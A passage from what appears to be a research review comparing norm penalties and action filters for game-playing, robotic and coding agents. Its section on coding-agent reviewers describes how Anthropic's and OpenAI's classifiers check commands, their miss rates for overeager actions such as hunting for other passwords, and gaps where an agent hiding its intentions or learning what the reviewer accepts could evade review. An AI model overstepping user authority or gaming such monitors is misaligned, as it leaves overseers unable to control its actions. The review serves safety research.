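In a further experiment, Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers' preference for the reward-only agents, so that the filter favored violations. At α = 0.2, the violation total still fell from 162 to 107.8, close to the 106.0 they got when the filter steered away from violations. Points fell to 19.3, compared with 19.2 under the original filter. At that strength, the direction of the norm made hardly any difference to either number. The most likely explanation is that the coin toss keeps taking the agent off its learned route to points, so it starts to behave like a random player, who earns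 few points and commits fewer violations than an agent trained to win.

The classifiers' own effect is clearer at higher strengths and on single measures. At α = 0.8, steering toward deception gave a score of 158.8 and steering away from it gave 70.6. For killing, the scores were 144.4 and 74.1. A designer can therefore strongly control a chosen behavior without retraining anything, which is the main argument for the filter.

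Much of the loss in points may be avoidable. The killing classifier labels 92.5% of options correctly and killings are rare, so a filter that acted only on flagged options would interfere with fewer than one in ten. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest adjusting the classification thresholds in future work.

### How far the comparison with the conscience goes

The conscience is also a decision-time filter rather than a norm penalty in training. A classifier scores each option for immorality, disutility and power, and the agent subtracts 1 or 2 from the option's Q-value for each score above a threshold.

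It is unclear whether the conscience also runs while the agent is being scored. Mujtaba and colleagues write that it biases Q-values "during training" and do not mention evaluation. *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) describes methods of this kind as scoring each action "at runtime". In the original Jiminy Cricket experiments the conscience was on, because Hendrycks and colleagues averaged results over the last 50 episodes of training. If it was on here too, the policy and the filter produced the 105.7 together. It would be a more impressive result for training if the conscience was off and the policy produced the 105.7 alone.

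The classifiers also learned from different data. Those behind the deployment-only filter learned from MACHIAVELLI's own labels. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) write in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that the conscience learned what counts as immoral from the ETHICS dataset. They point out that in Pan and colleagues' original tests, the conscience improved ten kinds of behavior but made deception, betrayal and trespassing worse. They suggest that ETHICS does not clearly label white lies and lies of omission as wrong. The filter's advantage on deception could therefore come from better training data rather than from when the classifier is applied.

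Averaging over agents that each avoid one kind of violation puts the filter at a disadvantage against the conscience, which discourages several kinds of harm at once. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from two kinds of violation together at α = 0.5, the agents averaged 96.8 total violations and 14.1 points.

The results also come from only ten games, which differ widely. The reward-only agent's score for killing averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190 across games. The filter's improvements on stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. The ten games come from a test set that Pan and colleagues chose because points and harm are correlated in it, so a reward-only agent looks worse there than it would across the whole benchmark.

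### Planning ahead and running out of options

Li and colleagues object that such a filter judges each action alone. It can permit a step that looks harmless but leaves only harmful steps available, as the chute did in the map game. It can also forbid a small wrong that would prevent a larger one, such as lying to a guard to stop a murder. They propose a constrained training method in which the agent also weighs later violations.

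Part of their method could serve a filter as well. Their agent has a second network, M, that estimates future violations. After each action, the learning rule moves M(s, a) toward

c + γ · M(s′, a′),

where c is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if not, and a′ is the action the policy would take next. This is Q-learning's idea with violations in place of points. In the map game with γ at 0.9, sliding down the chute would get a score of 0.81, two moves before the theft. A designer could leave the reward alone and consult M only when the agent acts.

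Such a filter is less convenient, though, because M has to learn from play in the particular game and can't carry over to a new one as the ModernBERT classifiers do. M's estimates also assume that the agent will keep acting as it did while M was learning, but a strong filter changes how the agent acts. Li and colleagues trained M on the benchmark's human labels, so their experiments don't include the errors that a learned norm model would add.

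The next objection is that a filter can leave the agent without an acceptable option. Mujtaba and colleagues mention scenes in which every choice involves a violation. A strict ban on violations would stop the game in such a scene. The mixing rule always produces a choice, because its probabilities sum to one, and it favors the option that the classifiers rate least likely to violate a norm.

Whether that option is the lesser evil depends on which classifiers are running. Killing and deception were negatively correlated across the steered agents, and Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a killing. In such a scene, a filter that targets only deception may push an agent toward killing. Running both classifiers helps, but the present method gives them equal weight, which treats a lie as being as bad as a killing. The designer could correct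 this by changing the weights, again without retraining.

Unlike an agent that has to pick from a printed list, a language model agent can write a different command, ask the user or stop, and developers have designed their filters around these options.

### Reviewers for coding agents

In 2026 several companies began using a classifier to check the actions of their coding agents, which are language models that run commands on a user's computer. The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorized a risky command, so it is similar to a norm model but does not judge everyday morality. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has one, and the two most detailed accounts come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

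In March, Anthropic released auto mode for its agent Claude Code. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes it as an alternative to letting the agent skip permission checks altogether. Before the release, the agent by default asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, and over time they stopped paying close attention, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

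In auto mode, actions that only read information go ahead unchecked, as do edits to files in the user's project. The rest go to a classifier with two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage examines the same information again and reasons before it decides. The company measured the errors on commands from its own employees and on invented attempts to leak data:

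| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real commands) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user allowed, such as searching for other passwords when the agent's own fails. The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more of these actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up some proposed changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the shared history of those changes.

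The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve actions it would otherwise block. Adding those explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. By contrast, the reviewer for OpenAI's agent Codex typically receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's documentation.

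By August Anthropic had made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one plainly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous requests, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Their attention also faded during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous requests early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

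*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for Codex. The reviewer, a separate language model, approved 99.1% of the real requests it received at OpenAI and denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions.

All of these figures come from companies assessing their own products. A much less favorable result comes second-hand from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarizes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how clearly the user had specified the task. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that overstepped the user's authority and blocked 22 of the 111 that did not. A language model, with human checks, decided which actions counted as overstepping. If the result holds up, the classifier's error rate depends heavily on how vague the instructions are.

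Coding agents also show that norms can change without retraining. Anthropic's classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, and users can edit them in plain text. An organization can list the code repositories and web domains it trusts, and can add fixed prohibitions that apply before the classifier runs. Codex likewise accepts a separate policy for each company or user.

The agent also receives the record of each block. When the Codex reviewer denies an action, it returns a reason, and in more than half of cases the agent then finds an acceptable way to continue. Claude Code works similarly, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. This is a good answer to the worry that the agent will run out of options. But the feedback also gives the agent a chance to learn, within one session, what the reviewer will accept, so the agent can still work against a classifier that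 played no part in training. Trębacz and colleagues write that an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, and they monitor for attempts to game the reviewer. Both companies' systems stop the agent or hand control to a person after repeated denials.

The remaining objection is that a filter requires extra computation for as long as the agent is in use, because its classifier must keep running. In MACHIAVELLI, running ten classifiers on four options takes 40 calls for a single choice. Small models like ModernBERT keep the computation manageable. For coding agents, Anthropic and OpenAI reduce it further by choosing which actions to check. Anthropic's slower second stage runs only on actions that the first stage flags. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stay inside a restricted area of the computer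 and run without review. The reviewer examines the other 720 and denies seven.

Each such saving leaves some actions unexamined. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the restricted area, where the reviewer never checks, or by submitting a request that looks harmless. They recommend other monitoring for that case and warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

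## The case for combining the two

An agent trained with a norm penalty learns to plan around the norm, but a designer who wants a different norm has to retrain it. A filter used only at deployment is easy to change, but the agent keeps heading for points that the filter blocks it from collecting. Researchers have tried four designs in which the norm model's verdict affects both what the agent learns and which actions it can take, and each avoids part of this trade-off.

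### Teaching the norm to the action proposer

GALAD, the text-game agent that Ammanabrolu and colleagues built, gets its norms before it learns any task, because Delphi's judgments weight the examples that train its action proposer. The roughly 690,000 examples come from two collections of transcripts. One records people playing more than 500 text games, and the other comes from programs that play 31 games perfectly. None of the Jiminy Cricket games is among them. For a command a in context c, the training loss is

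L = −λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · log P(a | c),

where P(a | c) is the probability that the proposer gives to the command and λ is a constant. The middle factor is Delphi's weight; without it, this would be ordinary language-model training.

A proposer that fits this loss perfectly suggests each command in proportion to how often players typed it, multiplied by 1 − P(bad). In an invented example, a fifth of players steal a map in one scene, Delphi gives the theft a 90% chance of being bad, and everything else players type is harmless. The proposer then suggests the theft about 2.4% of the time instead of 20%. If the agent draws ten commands, the theft appears on about 22% of its lists, down from 89%. GALAD's sampling method lowers the figure further because it discards the least likely continuations. But when the theft does reach the list, its Q-value is as high as before, and nothing else stops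 the agent from choosing it.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran GALAD on all 25 Jiminy Cricket games, starting each game from five different points. They compared it with CMPS, the agent from the original benchmark that keeps a filter active during training. The harm score counts bad acts toward the agent itself as well as toward others, regardless of severity.

| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
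| No norm model | 2.35 | 3.48 |
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| CMPS with GALAD's transcripts | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| GALAD plus a norm penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| GALAD plus a filter | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| GALAD plus a filter that uses the true labels | 0.45 | 3.52 |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad actions | 2.20 | 3.49 |

GALAD did 15% less harm than CMPS. The paper's headline figure of 25% is the reduction in harm per percentage point of the game completed. A fairer comparison is with the CMPS agent that learned from the same transcripts as GALAD. GALAD did 42% less harm than that agent and completed slightly more of the games. The extra transcripts evidently contain a lot of bad behavior, since they raised CMPS's harm from 1.48 to 2.16.

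GALAD's average improvement over CMPS was very uneven across games. It did less harm than CMPS in twelve games, more in twelve, and the same in one. Without the three games in which it improved most (*Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*), the two averages are practically equal. The agents also used different norm models, the ETHICS classifier for CMPS and the much larger Delphi for GALAD, so some of the improvement may come from better judgments rather than from the stage at which they were used.

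The results in the lower half of the table appear to be evidence against combining methods. Adding a norm penalty to GALAD reduced its completion by a third and increased harm. Adding a filter also lowered completion and increased harm. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that it is easier to teach the norm beforehand, because penalties and filters give the agent two goals to balance and add noise to its learning.

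That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The added penalty and filter used a smaller Delphi, with under a billion parameters, and even that model made the agent up to five times slower. The penalty was the model's score multiplied by a weight of 10, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had deducted 0.5, and only when the score was above a threshold. If the deduction is ten times P(bad), the agent loses half a point for a harmless command that the model gives a 5% chance of being bad. The 0.07 rise in harm with the filter may be noise, because standard deviations in the main comparison were as high as 0.1.

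The filter that used the benchmark's true labels cut GALAD's harm by nearly two thirds and its completion by only 6%. A second check on the agent's choices is therefore worth having if it is accurate. The smaller Delphi apparently wasn't accurate enough to improve on what the proposer had already learned. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) later paired the same kind of proposer with a classifier for personality traits, which constrained the agent's choice among the proposed commands, so the proposer and the filter can come from different sources. The norm inside the proposer is harder to replace than the filter, because a designer has to grade the transcripts again and retrain the proposer.

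### Charging the agent for corrections

If the filter stays on during training, the agent may not learn that its proposals were bad. Suppose the filter replaces both "stab the guard" and "shove the guard" with "wait". Both proposals then receive the same reward as waiting, so all three end up with the same Q-value and the agent has no reason to stop proposing the stabbing.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, for agents whose actions are sets of numbers, such as motor thrusts. Many unsafe actions lead to the same safe one, which the paper calls action aliasing. The agent learns by adjusting its action in whatever direction raises the estimated value, but aliasing means that the estimate doesn't change in the direction that would bring the action back within the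 limits. In the paper's example, the agent's own action never becomes safe, and the filter's substitute isn't the best safe action.

The usual remedy is a correction penalty:

r′ = r − α · ‖u − ũ‖²,

where u is the action the agent proposed, ũ is the action the filter let through, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. Here α is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a filter limits thrust to 1, and α is 1. Proposing a thrust of 1.5 costs 0.25 points, proposing 3 costs 4 points, and proposing 1 costs nothing. The agent can now tell which way to move.

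A correction penalty also avoids the problem of agents breaking a norm whenever the reward exceeds the penalty. Under an ordinary norm penalty of 0.5, an agent that steals a map worth 10 points receives the penalty but keeps the map. With a filter and a correction penalty, an agent that tries to steal the map receives the penalty and doesn't get the map. It would always do better to propose the permitted action directly, which leads to the same result without the penalty. This holds however small α is and however valuable the map, so the designer doesn't need to know how much the agent could gain by stealing.

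*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested the method on a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight and earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The allowed space was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would have broken the limits. The filter used a physics model to predict the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change to its action that kept it within the limits.

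One group of controllers trained with the filter on and paid for corrections. Their practice flights also began only in positions from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The other controllers trained without the filter, some of them with a fixed penalty for each violation, and met it only in the final test:

| Training | Return in the test, with the filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
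|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 0.22% |

The combined method greatly reduces violations during training, but it performs only slightly better than the best controller trained with an ordinary penalty (214.1 against 210.3, with standard deviations of about 14). Flights with a real drone gave similar results. Out of a possible 375 points, the combined method earned 316.1, the controller with a violation penalty 311.7, and the one with neither 263.5, though each flew only five times. A designer who could tolerate violations while the drone learned could therefore get most of the benefit over a deployment-only filter by using a penalty in training and a filter afterwards.

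In the simulation, each training step took about five times longer with the filter. But controllers trained with the filter and safe starting positions passed a return of 200 in about 40% as many steps as standard training required.

α matters in practice, although in theory it shouldn't matter because the best policy never needs correcting and so is never penalized. A learning agent varies its actions at random, and some of those variations cross the limit. A high α penalizes these accidents heavily, which probably explains why the drone at α = 100 flew more smoothly but followed the path less well. Markgraf and colleagues also note that the penalty changes the goal the agent is optimizing. A low α, however, left the drone badly dependent on the filter.

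This method needs some adaptation to move from drones to social norms. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the agent according to the size of the correction, but there is no obvious distance between "stab the guard" and "wait". A designer could use a fixed penalty or scale it to the norm model's score. Either way, the agent also receives a penalty when the norm model flags a harmless action. It then learns not to propose that action, and can keep avoiding it even after someone corrects the norm model.

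### Training under the filter that will stay in place

If the same filter will run for as long as the agent does, the designer may not need any penalty. In the earlier map game, a chute leads to a cellar with a map to steal and no way back. This time a filter turns every attempted theft into waiting, from the first training game onward. The agent slides down the chute, tries to steal the map and gets nothing. After enough attempts the chute's value falls to 0, while the honest route is still worth 0.729. The agent learns to avoid the chute, although the game's reward for theft never changed and the filter never blocked the chute.

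Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that under certain conditions this costs nothing in the long run. They call an action safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A perfect filter has two properties:

- whatever the agent proposes, the filter outputs a safe action;
- if the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

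Their theorem has three parts. Training under a perfect filter never leads to failure. A learning algorithm that would converge on an ordinary task also converges on the filtered one. And a policy whose return on the filtered task is within ε of the best possible is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it runs through the same filter.

The third part follows from the two properties. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still learn any of them, and it turns every other policy into a safe one. The agent can therefore behave in exactly the same ways in the filtered task as it could if it were restricted to safe policies, so the best return is the same in both cases.

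The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change, that every training run starts from a safe position, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment behaves the same way throughout. It doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked whether the car could still stop safely afterward. With this filter, the car had no violations in training across five runs of each task. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. With that one, the car had some violations, but fewer than with either of the two standard methods without a filter. Both filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as those of the standard methods.

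*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to contests between two robots. If both robots train under perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its policy, then no opponent that also plays safely can exploit either of them in the real game. The proof is again that any safe change of policy that would help in the real game was already available in the filtered one.

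Wu and colleagues' experiments are more relevant than the drone tests to the choice between penalties and filters. Two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Wu and colleagues trained a filter by having a simulated adversary try to force the robot into a failure. They then trained one set of policies under this filter and others with standard methods, and tested the others both with and without the filter.

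| Training | Filter in the test | Win rate, race | Safe games, race | Win rate, attack and defense | Safe games, attack and defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
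| Self-adjusting penalty | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Game ends at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Game ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

In the race, adding the filter after training made the other robots safer and hardly changed how often they won. In the game of attack and defense, it lowered all three methods' win rates by up to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter often interrupted them. The policy trained under the filter had learned tactics that seldom triggered it, without a correction penalty or information about how the filter worked. That policy was also designed to be hard to beat. In the race, its most successful opponent had a win rate only 11 percentage points above its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other policies.

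The robots then faced a human opponent, ten times in each role. The filtered policy succeeded in 70% of its attacks and 70% of its defenses. The policy trained with a fixed penalty, this time without the filter, succeeded in 30% of its attacks and 40% of its defenses. Ten trials per role is a small sample, but the filtered policy also did better in the simulated tournament, which had more than 31,000 games per method.

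Norm models are unlikely to match these numbers. The filters here guard physical safety, where a sensor can measure a failure and a simulator can often predict it. Norm models are far less reliable, and they both flag harmless commands and miss real violations.

Each kind of error breaks a different part of the theorem. If the filter blocks a harmless command that a puzzle requires, training can't recover the lost points, because the best permitted policy is no longer available. If the filter misses a violation, the violation still earns its full reward, and the agent has all of training to find it. Wu and colleagues say that guarantees for imperfect filters remain an open question even for robots.

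### Separate estimates for task and norm

The remaining design keeps the verdict out of the task reward. Like the agent of Li and colleagues, this one learns a separate estimate of future violations, and it combines that estimate with the task value only when it chooses an action:

Q(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) − w · Q_norm(s, a).

The weight w sets how much a violation counts. In the map game, sliding down the chute has a task value and a norm value of 0.81 each. At w = 0.5 the combined value is 0.405, the same as with a norm penalty of 0.5 in training, and the agent takes the honest route. At w = 0.05 the combined value is about 0.77, and the agent steals. A user can change w without retraining, much as with the mixing weight α in the filter of Mujtaba and colleagues, but this agent still plans ahead.

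Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, develop this for any number of reward components. After each step, the learning rule moves every component's estimate toward

r_k + γ · Q_k(s′, a*),

where r_k is the reward for that component and a* is the action with the best combined value in the new situation. They call the list of weights a strategy mask. A weight of zero hides a component from the agent's choices, although the agent goes on learning its value.

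Keane and colleagues tested the method on lying in the card game Coup. Each player holds hidden cards, and each card permits certain moves. Players may claim cards they don't have, but they lose a card if someone challenges a false claim. The agent's reward had four separate components, worth 10 points for winning and 1 point each for a successful lie, a successful challenge, and luring an opponent into a mistaken challenge. The agent trained with only the winning component switched on, against a large pool of earlier agents. The researchers then changed the weight on lying, without further training, and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting.

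When lying counted in the agent's favor with a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies, and it won less often. When lying counted against it, lies fell to nearly zero and the win rate barely changed. The pattern held when each version of the agent played the opponents that were hardest for it, although all versions won less. The researchers attribute this to Coup having few situations in which lying is worthwhile. An agent that has to stop lying changes only those moves, while an agent rewarded for lying does it even when the risk is high.

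This is an impressive result for a change made after training, but the setting made the task easier. A lie in Coup is a claim that doesn't match the player's cards, so the program could label every lie correctly without a norm model. The method also works only for agents that choose actions by their estimated values. Keane and colleagues don't know how to extend it to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly.

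With a learned norm model, the classifier would have to score the agent's actions during training. The agent's norm estimates would then replace the classifier, which saves computation. The user could still change how much the norm matters, but changing what it forbids would require more training. For example, an agent that has learned to predict theft has no estimate for lying until it trains on lies.

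Separate estimates also let a designer rank the norm above the task instead of weighing one against the other. The agent first finds the actions with the best norm value and then picks the best of these for the task, so the size of the punishment doesn't matter. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also kept the two objectives separate. A theorem prover decided during training which actions broke a rule, and the method worked with several ways of balancing the objectives, whatever the size of the punishment. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also selects actions by ranked Q-values, and warns that agents may practice "norm avoidance", which means bringing about an exception to a rule and then doing what the rule would otherwise have forbidden.

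Changing the weight after training can make the agent's estimates wrong, because each estimate depends on what the agent expects to do next, which depends on the weight it trained with. Suppose a shop sells the map. Inside, stealing it is worth 1 point and counts as one violation, while paying for it is worth 0.9 points. An agent that trains with w = 0 always steals, so it learns that entering the shop leads to 0.9 points of discounted reward and 0.9 discounted violations. If a user then sets w to 2, the agent values entering at 0.9 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.9 and stays outside. But its estimates inside the shop are correct, so if it went in, it would pay. Entering is therefore worth 0.81, with no violation.

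The agent can also predict too few violations. An agent that trains with w = 2 learns to pay, so it predicts no violations when it enters. If the user lowers w to 0.05, stealing scores 0.95 and paying scores 0.9, so the agent steals even though it predicted no violations.

Keane and colleagues prove that the combined estimate converges to the correct value for the weights used in training. The proof doesn't cover components with a weight of zero, and their agent learned about lying with a weight of zero. They suspect that zero is the best training weight for a behavior the user may later want to discourage, because moving from neutral to negative is a smaller change than moving from reward to punishment, but they leave the question open. The mismatch between the training weights and those used later did little damage in Coup. It should matter more in long games, where an early choice depends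 on many later ones. A designer who knows roughly how strict the agent will have to be can reduce the problem by training with a weight close to the one it will need.

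## Experiments that tried both choices on the same tasks

Only a few studies have tested a norm penalty and a norm filter with the same verdicts on the same tasks, which is necessary to find out which works better. In most of them, the filter left fewer violations than the penalty, and it reduced the agent's task score by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the whole score. The two oldest studies date from 2021, when agents were far weaker, but later researchers have reused their games and methods.

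### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues trained agents made of two networks. One network, the actor, gives each available action a preference L(a), and a softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. The other, the critic, predicts future reward, and training moves the actor toward choices that turn out better than predicted. For each action, the *Goofus & Gallant* model supplies a normative score N and a non-normative score B. The researchers used these scores in three ways, where r is the task reward:

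| Agent | What the verdict changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| GG-pos | The reward | r′ = r · N |
| GG-mix | The reward | r′ = r · (N − B) |
| GG-shaped | The choice among actions | L′(a) = L(a) · (N − B) |

GG-shaped learns from the ordinary task reward and keeps its filter on throughout training. The researchers trained every agent five times in each of three games.

In the easiest game, Playground World, the agent is on a sports team and has to put on its gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, but neither earns any reward. All the agents learned to collect the full task reward. About 40% of the actions of GG-pos and GG-shaped counted as normative, while the agent without a norm model learned to skip such actions. This measure was loose, because it counted any action that was not needed for the shortest solution and did not lose the game,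 so interrupting a teammate would also count as normative.

Superhero World, the game with the informant and the bank robbers, is a better test because the agent can reach its goal with or without violence. The agent without a norm model preferred the shorter, violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost every time. GG-shaped took it more than half the time, but not consistently. Here, changing the reward reduced violations more than filtering did, and all of the agents still earned the full task reward.

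Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the filter's inconsistency to the wording of the action descriptions. At each step the game randomly drew one of three crowdworkers' descriptions of an action, and the norm model misjudged some of them. A misjudged description changes a filtered agent's choice immediately, whereas an agent trained on altered rewards learns from the average over many visits. Suppose the three descriptions of a peaceful action have gaps N − B of 0.10, 0.10 and −0.05. The average is 0.05, so the action still earns a positive reward under GG-mix, but the filter disfavors it a third of the time.

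Averaging can't help if the description is always the misjudged one. Training GG-mix with one fixed set of descriptions at a time showed this. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the remaining set, the new wording reversed the norm model's judgment of some actions, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent behavior. The test covered only GG-mix, so it doesn't show whether GG-shaped would have done better or worse with the same wording.

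In Clerk World the result was the opposite. The agent works in a post office and earns a small reward for each form it finds and stamps. Whenever it helps a customer or a coworker, one randomly chosen form stops giving a reward. The game has no obvious violations, so it measures whether the agent gives up points to be helpful. GG-pos and GG-mix almost never helped. GG-shaped was two to six times as normative as the others throughout training, and it earned about 40% of the best task score.

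The reward agents ignored the customers because their formulas multiplied the task reward by a norm term. The norm model gave helping an average normative score of 0.36, the same as stamping. If a stamped form is worth 1 point, GG-pos earns 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 for stamping and 0 × 0.36 = 0 for helping. No norm score could have made the reward for helping positive. The agents received no normative reward when they helped, whereas Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A version that added λ · (N − B) to the task reward would have rewarded the agent for helping. Clerk World therefore exposes a fault in two formulas and is weak evidence against norm rewards in general.

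The 40% figure also probably overstates how much helping reduces task reward. The norm model rated walking in all four directions as more non-normative than normative; "go south" averaged 0.37 for non-normative and 0.28 for normative. GG-shaped's formula reverses the sign of the actor's preference when the normative score is the lower of the two, so a filtered agent whose actor favored walking toward a form became less likely to do so. GG-pos and GG-mix avoided this error because walking earns no task reward. The researchers note that a late fall in task reward did not come from an increase in helping.

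### Twenty-five games and a much stronger filter

Hendrycks and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Jiminy Cricket. Their filter, CMPS (Commonsense Morality Policy Shaping), subtracts 10 from an action's Q-value whenever a classifier trained on ETHICS flags the action. The filter was on throughout training. The penalty agent chose actions by its ordinary Q-values but lost 0.5 points of reward each time it took an action that the same classifier flagged. The researchers trained each agent on all 25 games from five starting points, for up to 15,000 steps, and averaged results over the last 50 playthroughs. They also ran both methods with the benchmark's own labels in place of the classifier.

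| Agent | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Filter (CMPS) | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Filter with graded scores | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Filter with a classifier of pleasantness | 2.44 | 3.96 |
| Penalty of 0.5, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Filter, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |

With the learned classifier, the penalty reduced immorality by 31% and the filter by 39%. With true labels, the penalty reduced it by 60% and the filter by 96%. The filter's lead with the learned classifier was modest but fairly consistent. The filter had the lower immorality score in 18 of the 25 games. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4% of the time. Three games (*Moonmist*, *Suspect* and *Border Zone*) account for more than half of the difference between the averages.

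Hendrycks and colleagues write that the filter's reduction was 64%, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is 39%. They probably divided the drop by the new score instead of the old one, which gives about 65%. The same mistake would explain why they report a 34% reduction in the most severe acts, from 0.054 with CMPS to 0.040 with the pleasantness classifier, when it is 26%. They also write that the filter lowered immorality in 23 games, but it did so in 22 according to their table.

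The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of where the norm model's verdict is applied, because the filter was much stronger than the penalty. In a single choice between otherwise equal actions, lowering one Q-value by 0.5, the size of the penalty, cuts the odds of choosing that action by 39%, while lowering it by 10, the size of the filter, divides the odds by about 22,000. The researchers did not try a penalty of 10 or a filter of 0.5. With true labels, the 0.5 penalty still cut immorality by 60%, more than the 39% for a single choice, perhaps because it also lowered the value of moves that lead to violations.

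Changes to the filter mattered more than the choice between filter and penalty. When Hendrycks and colleagues fed the classifier's graded scores into the filter without a threshold, immorality rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and completion fell. When they kept the threshold but replaced the moral classifier with one that predicts how pleasant a situation is, immorality rose to 2.44. Both filters did worse than the penalty. Each change raised immorality by just over 0.5, about twice the 0.25 gap between the penalty and CMPS.

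The researchers also scored the filtered agent with the classifier still checking each of its choices, but scored the penalty agent without the classifier. This gave the filtered agent an advantage regardless of what either agent had learned.

The penalty with true labels beat the filter in one game, *Witness*, where they scored 0.77 and 1.06 respectively. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the filtered agent commits only the violations that it can't avoid. If every command on its list in a scene is immoral, the filter subtracts 10 from the value of each, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The agent loses no reward for the violation, so it has no reason to avoid that scene next time. A penalty, by contrast, lowers the value of the moves that lead there. The result in *Witness* is consistent with this explanation, but a difference in one game can't confirm it.

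Completion hardly changed in either comparison, but these agents completed less than 4% of the games. Human experts' walkthroughs complete everything and have an average immorality of 14.12, because finishing the games requires a good deal of wrongdoing. A strict filter might therefore reduce completion much more for an agent able to get that far than for one that gets stuck near its starting point. Completion also changed more in some individual games than it did on average. With true labels, the filter lowered completion from 5.32% to 2.57% in *Zork I* and raised it from 12.19% to 15.47% in *Zork III*.

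### One supervisor in both roles

Neufeld's 2022 study is smaller but compares the two choices more directly. It used the same rule-based supervisor to punish the agent during training, to filter its actions only at deployment, and to do both. The supervisor relies on the theorem prover mentioned earlier, so it isn't a learned norm model.

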